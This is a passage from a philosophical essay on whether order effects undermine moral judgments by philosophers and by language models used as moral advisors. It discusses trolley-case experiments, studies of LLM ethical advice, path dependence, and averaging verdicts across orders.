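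She also argues that unstable opinions are harmless if the people who hold them know they are unstable. She appeals to John Rawls, who thought that moral theory should rest on considered judgments, which are confident, attentive and stable. A philosopher who knows that their verdict on Switch wavers won't treat it as a considered judgment. Jennifer Cole Wright found that order had less effect on lay people's verdicts when they were confident in them, which suggests that people can partly sense when their verdicts are unstable.

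Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results count against this reply, because philosophers who claimed a stable opinion were affected as much as the others. A defender can still doubt the self-reports, since some philosophers may have claimed a confidence they didn't have because they were reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable. Rini proposes a better test, which would question the same philosophers twice, let them answer "not sure", and record their confidence each time. If confident verdicts changed, the third premise would be hard to deny.

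### Is a survey the right place to look for expertise?

Kauppinen objects that these experiments separate intuitions from the work that gives them their value. He compares judging a thought experiment well to judging a painting, which may require knowing its history and comparing it with other works. Philosophers ask about Switch because they want to know whether the way someone causes a death makes a moral difference, and they consider it together with other cases that bear on that question. They also revise their first verdicts in light of principles and criticism, and defer to colleagues who know the subject better. On this view, there is no reason to expect philosophers to outperform lay people on isolated cases in a questionnaire.

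The sceptic can reply that the 2015 experiment supplied some of what Kauppinen wants. Participants were told to think about arguments and variants, and they saw the cases in a pair that any ethicist would recognise. But this reply is only moderately strong, because fifteen seconds of thinking alone at a web page is a poor substitute for months of argument with colleagues.

A stronger reply is that philosophers' verdicts may reflect the order in which the literature introduced the cases. Commenting on Schwitzgebel's article, the philosopher Mike Otsuka quoted his 2008 suggestion that philosophers may accept diverting the trolley in looping cases because Thomson introduced Loop alongside Switch. He had tried a looping case of his own on undergraduates who had just considered the footbridge case and hadn't yet met Switch. Most of those who gave an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one. If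 he is right, years of discussion could preserve an order effect instead of removing it, and a verdict that helped discredit the Doctrine of Double Effect would be partly a result of publication order.

A show of hands in a lecture is weak evidence, though. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and had seen no strong relationship between the order in which authors presented the cases and the views they defended.

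### Expertise in argument

Perhaps philosophers' expertise lies in how they use their intuitions. Rini distinguishes the claim that philosophers have better intuitions from the claim that they use them better, for example by discarding doubtful ones. A finding that order affects their verdicts counts only against the first claim. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite evidence that philosophers reason well. In one study, philosophers did better than others on maths problems designed to tempt people into a wrong answer. In another, philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence more skilfully than schoolteachers.

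The 2012 finding about principles also threatened this version of the defence, since philosophers seemed to use their skill to justify verdicts that depended on order. The later experiment didn't reproduce that finding, so the threat is now much weaker. But it didn't show that philosophers correct for order. It found no detectable effect of order on the one question about the doctrine, although order had shifted the same people's verdicts on the cases.

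Expertise in argument also can't fully replace reliable intuitions. An argument against the Doctrine of Double Effect that relies on Loop is no better than the verdict on Loop, however carefully constructed. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, may not be safe from this problem, even though they often reject the use of intuitions about cases. Schwitzgebel recalled that ethicists who favoured consequentialism, the broader view that outcomes decide what is right, tended to show larger order effects than other ethicists. If that trend is real, holding a theory that treats Push and Switch alike doesn't stop people from rating them differently when Switch comes first.

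Sensitivity to order therefore casts the most doubt on arguments that depend on a fine comparison between two hard cases, and much less on philosophers' ability to find flaws in an argument or work out what a principle implies. Horvath and Wiegmann suggest that experiments might eventually support a piecemeal expertise defence, which would claim that philosophers resist particular biases better than other people in particular circumstances. They add that nobody can predict where those advantages lie without empirical evidence.

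## Does order sensitivity count against an AI system as a moral judge?

Supporters of artificial moral advisors, AI systems that help people think through ethical problems, expect them to be more consistent and impartial than human advisers. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) describes this hope and the objection that moral reasoning has to adapt to circumstances. A model whose verdict depends on the order of the material is less consistent than supporters hope. How much this matters depends on the kind of failure and whether users can correct for it.

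### Advice that people rate highly

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States rate advice on 50 ethical dilemmas. The advice came from GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

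The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects, in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, that people who read quickly may fail to appreciate an answer Appiah thought about for a long time. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) partly addresses this, because its raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. The study used 20 of Appiah's dilemmas that appeared after GPT-4's release, so the model couldn't have memorised his answers. Raters found GPT-4's advice and Appiah's equally useful, and when they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but there were so few of them that the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

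Style may explain part of these results. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) found that people preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to those of undergraduates, and a reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributed the preference to wording.

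None of these studies could have detected an order effect, because raters saw only one reply from the model on each dilemma. Suppose a model advises someone to report a colleague when the argument for reporting comes last, and advises against reporting him when that argument comes first. Both replies could be thoughtful and well written and get high ratings. Nobody tested Appiah for order effects either.

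*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, describes the paper's example of a model that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it answered in its own words or chose from a list. The paper recommends testing each scenario in different wordings and formats, and using unfamiliar cases that a model can't answer from memory.

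Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) show in *Discerning What Matters* that how well models compare with people can depend heavily on the choice of cases. On twelve published vignettes, 590 people compared the answers of six models with those of ordinary people, and no model did significantly worse on any of five measures. But when the researchers wrote new scenarios that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying those facts.

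### Is a reversed verdict like a wrong sum?

Tennant and colleagues argue that a model which answers 3 + 1 = 4 but 1 + 3 = 5 has a basic problem with arithmetic, and that we can tell this without reading its working. Similarly, they say, a model that reaches conflicting verdicts on one dilemma after an arbitrary change in presentation has a flaw in its moral reasoning. One attraction of this argument is that it doesn't require knowing the right verdict. The researchers deliberately chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree.

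The analogy is good when the order carries no information, as when an experimenter shuffles the evidence in a criminal case. It is weaker in a conversation, where a user's last argument may indicate what they want. Tennant and colleagues stress that a verdict should change when relevant facts arrive. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee should go, unless they learn on the way that their child has had a medical emergency.

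Dilemmas also differ from sums in that two conflicting answers can both be acceptable. If two acts are equally defensible, a model that switches its recommendation when the order is reversed may have given acceptable advice both times. Its mistake would then be overconfidence, since a competent judge would say in both orders that the considerations are closely balanced. A swing from "definitely do it" to "definitely do not" therefore counts against the model in a way that a swing between two hedged recommendations doesn't.

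A model that reverses its verdict on a close dilemma when the order changes may still be steady on a clear-cut one, as a philosopher may be. One wrong sum casts doubt on every other sum because addition is one procedure, but moral verdicts are less alike. A kitchen scale that wobbles by five grams can still distinguish a brick from a feather, even though it can't tell which of two similar letters is heavier. Order sensitivity does matter if the model states its verdicts on close and clear-cut dilemmas equally firmly, because the user then can't tell which verdicts to distrust.

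Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, object more generally to such arguments because they think the principle that order-sensitive judgments are unreliable is ambiguous. On one reading, people's judgments clearly are order-sensitive, but the principle is false. On the other, the evidence that judgments are order-sensitive is weak, and the principle would also discredit deliberation, testimony, memory and perception.

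The objection about weak evidence probably applies less to models than to people. A person who has judged Push before Switch can't forget it and start again in the other order, so most experiments compare different groups of people. But a researcher can give the same model both orders in fresh sessions and see directly how much its verdict depends on order. The rest of the objection applies to models too. Memory and perception are useful even though order affects them, which suggests that the size of an order effect matters more than its existence.

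### Steady without being competent

A model that answers "no" to every question about whether an act is permissible has no order effect, but it would also answer that rescuing a drowning child is not permissible. Asking whether the rescue is *wrong* would reveal the problem, because the model would answer "no" again and contradict itself.

A model that ranked wrongs alphabetically by the first word of their descriptions would give the same ranking whatever order the wrongs were presented in. It would pass the transitivity test that Wasson and colleagues use, although its ranking would have nothing to do with morality. They acknowledge this and treat a consistent ranking as necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values.

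Kilov and colleagues also draw a comparison with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Similarly, predicting people's moral verdicts, whatever order the dilemmas come in, does not prove that a system understands morality.

A better test includes both changes that should alter the verdict and changes that should not. May gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually acceptable as part of a surprise party. Whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A model that responds correctly to both kinds of change gives better evidence of good moral judgment than a model that never changes its verdict.

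A model that is less sensitive to order may sometimes also be less responsive to relevant facts. In the experiment by Tennant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest recency effect of the four models when the arguments came in separate turns, but it also responded least to relevant new facts. On everyday dilemmas, such facts shifted its advice by at most 0.4 points, compared with up to 0.66 for the other models. One model is not enough to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason to measure both order sensitivity and responsiveness to relevant facts.

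Competence can't require a judge's verdicts to be completely unaffected by order, since not even specialists in ethics meet that standard. The requirement is better stated as a matter of degree, because the more a verdict depends on the order of presentation, the less it depends on the facts of the case.

### When an earlier case may change a verdict

A judge may learn something from Push that bears on Switch, as a student new to both cases might. If the lesson is sound, it applies to Switch regardless of which case the judge saw first. A judge who saw Switch first should therefore revise the earlier verdict, so that the final verdicts on both cases are the same in either order.

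Suppose a judge is inclined to say that pulling the lever in Switch is permissible, that pushing the person in Push is not, and that the two cases are alike in every way that matters. Any two of these answers are consistent, but all three can't be true. If the judge takes the questions one at a time and makes each new answer fit the earlier ones, it will have to go against its inclination on whichever question comes last.

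The last column of the table shows how well each outcome fits the judge's confidence. Each value is the product of the probabilities of the three answers, treated as independent, for a judge who is 80% sure that Switch is permissible, 95% sure that Push is not, and 60% sure that the cases are alike.

| Question that comes last | Are the cases alike? | Switch permissible? | Push permissible? | Fit with the judge's confidence |
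|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.024 |
| Switch | Yes | No | No | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.114 |
| Whether the cases are alike | No | Yes | No | 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.304 |

Each set of answers is consistent, so nobody who saw only one set would notice a problem. But the order of the dilemmas determined whether the judge rated pushing a man off a bridge as permissible.

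List, in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, proves that when a judge's earlier decisions constrain later ones, a strong kind of order dependence occurs if and only if the judge's initial leanings are inconsistent. A weaker kind occurs when the leanings are consistent but the judge fails to accept everything that follows from them. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use the same model to explain framing effects. In this kind of judge, an order effect comes from a conflict that existed before the first question.

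The remedy is to consider all three answers together and give up the one with the least support. The order of multiplication doesn't change the products in the table, so this judge would always end up with the last row and conclude that Push and Switch differ in some way that matters. This is a crude version of reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting verdicts and principles to each other until they fit. Real reflection is harder to reduce to a formula. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) argues that using this method to understand ethics computationally is misguided without a clear analysis of the moral concepts involved.

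Reflection may also leave two sets of answers tied. Breaking the tie by the order of the dilemmas is then no worse than tossing a coin, provided that the judge discloses it.

This suggests a way to tell learning from an order effect in a language model. A researcher can have the model judge both cases, then ask for final verdicts on both. In the invented figures used earlier, approval of Switch was 90% when it came first and 62% after Push. If the model learned something from Push, approval of Switch in the conversations that began with Switch should also fall to about 62% in the final verdicts. If it stays at 90%, the order has affected the result.

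The test is imperfect because a model may fail to revise out of a tendency to stick with its earlier answer instead of a considered refusal. One way to check is to remove the first verdict from the conversation and leave only the two cases. Nobody seems to have tried either version on a model.

Courts are a partial exception to the rule that final verdicts shouldn't depend on order. A precedent binds later judges because it came first, and the law might have developed differently if the cases had arrived in another order. People accept this because they plan their lives around earlier decisions. That reason applies to a chatbot only when someone has relied on its previous verdict.

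Order dependence also leaves decisions open to manipulation by people who set the agenda, as List shows. A user who wanted a model to approve of the push could ask about Switch first, get the model to agree that the cases are alike, and only then ask about Push. People can try this on each other too, but a user who fails with a model can open a new session and try another order as often as they like.

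### What averaging over orders can fix

A researcher can put the same questions to a model in every order, each time in a fresh session, and average the verdicts. This isn't possible with a human judge, who can judge a case for the first time only once. The averaged verdict no longer depends on the order a particular user chose, but whether it is also a better verdict depends on the kind of order effect.

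Averaging the verdicts from both orders works best when the orders distort the verdict in opposite directions and neither is closer to the truth. This is true of the order of answer options, and roughly true of the order of incriminating and exonerating evidence. If a model overrates by the same amount whichever piece of evidence comes last, the errors cancel.

Case order is different, because a case that comes first has nothing before it. In the invented example, the approval rate for Switch is 90% when it comes first and 62% when it follows Push, which averages to 76%. The better figure is 90% if Push distorts the model's view of Switch, and 62% if Push draws the model's attention to something important. The average is wrong either way, so the researcher still has to find out why the verdict shifted.

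Averaging a model's verdicts across orders can also hide disagreement between them. A model that approves of an act 90% of the time in one order and 10% of the time in the other has the same average as a model that approves 50% of the time in both. A user would want to know which model they were consulting. It would be more honest to give a verdict only if the model reaches it in both orders, and otherwise to report that the answer depends on the order of presentation.

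Averaging verdicts across orders does not correct mistakes that are the same in every order. A model that always underrates the interests of animals will underrate them just as much in the average. The averaged verdict may look more trustworthy because it no longer varies.

Another problem arises when verdicts on several cases have to be consistent with one another. The next table compares four ways of getting answers from a model with the same three conflicting leanings as the judge discussed earlier.

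| Procedure | Are the cases alike? | Switch permissible? | Push permissible? | Same in every order? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh session for each question | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| One conversation, with later answers made to fit | Depends on order | Depends on order | Depends on order | No | Yes |
| The majority answer to each question over all orders | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
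| All three answers weighed together | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The third row is surprising because every conversation behind it is consistent. The model changes its original answer to a question only when that question comes last, which happens in a third of the orders, so the majority vote restores the three conflicting leanings. Averaging removes the order effect by undoing the changes that made each conversation consistent.

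Averaging over the two orders can also hide inconsistency. Suppose that in one order a model always judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, and that in the other order it reverses all three judgments. Both sets of judgments are circular, but the averages are all 50%, as they would be for a judge who picks a consistent ranking at random each time. Something like this seems to have happened in the data of Wasson and colleagues, who checked whether a model's choices could come from a mixture of consistent rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed this check in all 12 of its sets of choices but passed when they averaged the sets. The averages covered six levels of severity as well as both orders, so they concealed more than the effect of order.

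These drawbacks matter most when a system decides many related cases. May and his co-authors mention organ transplant allocation as a decision for which people would want proof of moral competence. Judging each patient in a fresh session keeps earlier cases from influencing later ones. But the system then can't compare two patients who need the same organ, and its reasons for one patient may not fit its reasons for another.

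A hospital could instead put the same decided cases into every session as precedents. The model would then judge every patient's case in the same context, although the order of the precedents could still shift all the verdicts in the same direction. Ten precedents can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so the hospital could only average over a sample of them. It would probably do better to write down the principle behind the precedents and check whether the verdicts follow from it.

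### Are people any better?

If people are equally sensitive to order, a model's order effects are a weaker reason to prefer a human judge. The comparison is fair only when people and the model have done the same task, which is rare.

| Task | What the comparison shows | How well the designs match |
|---|---|---|
| Rating guilt after reading evidence in two orders | GPT-4o about as sensitive as people, GPT-5.2 less so | Well: same cases, scale and procedure |
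| Rating a claim about a man's or woman's profession | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o sensitive to the order of the names, people not detectably so | Well, but human ratings vary too much to rule out a similar effect |
| Choosing the worse of two moral violations | Models often inconsistent, while earlier work found people's choices consistent | Partly |
| Judging Push before or after Switch | People's verdicts on Switch shift | No known results for models |
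| Advising a user who raises arguments in two orders | Models favour the later argument | No human participants |

The two well-matched comparisons point in different directions, so they don't show that either people or models are steadier in general.

The comparison of moral violations is less useful than it looks. Wasson and colleagues adapted their task from a study in which people's choices mostly fitted consistent rankings, and four of the five models they tested had averaged rankings that resembled people's. But researchers have to estimate a person's probability of choosing each option from repeated answers, whereas Wasson and colleagues read the models' probabilities directly, before the models did any reasoning. A person who had to answer without thinking might also be less consistent.

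The figures for order effects in language models and in philosophers aren't comparable. Tennant and colleagues saw a model's advice reverse in 13–22% of cases, but this includes reversals by chance. The 19% of philosophers affected by order in the 2012 experiment is a difference between two groups, so opposite changes cancel out. The two studies also reordered different material.

Averaging over fresh sessions gives models an advantage over a single person, but institutions rarely leave hard decisions to one person. A fairer comparison is with a panel of people who each hear the cases in a different order and then vote. Such a panel could also cancel some order effects, but like the majority vote in the table above, it could give conflicting answers even if every member is consistent. If the panel avoided the conflict by letting earlier decisions bind later ones, the order of its agenda could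 decide the outcome, and List proves that under some conditions groups can't avoid this dependence on order.
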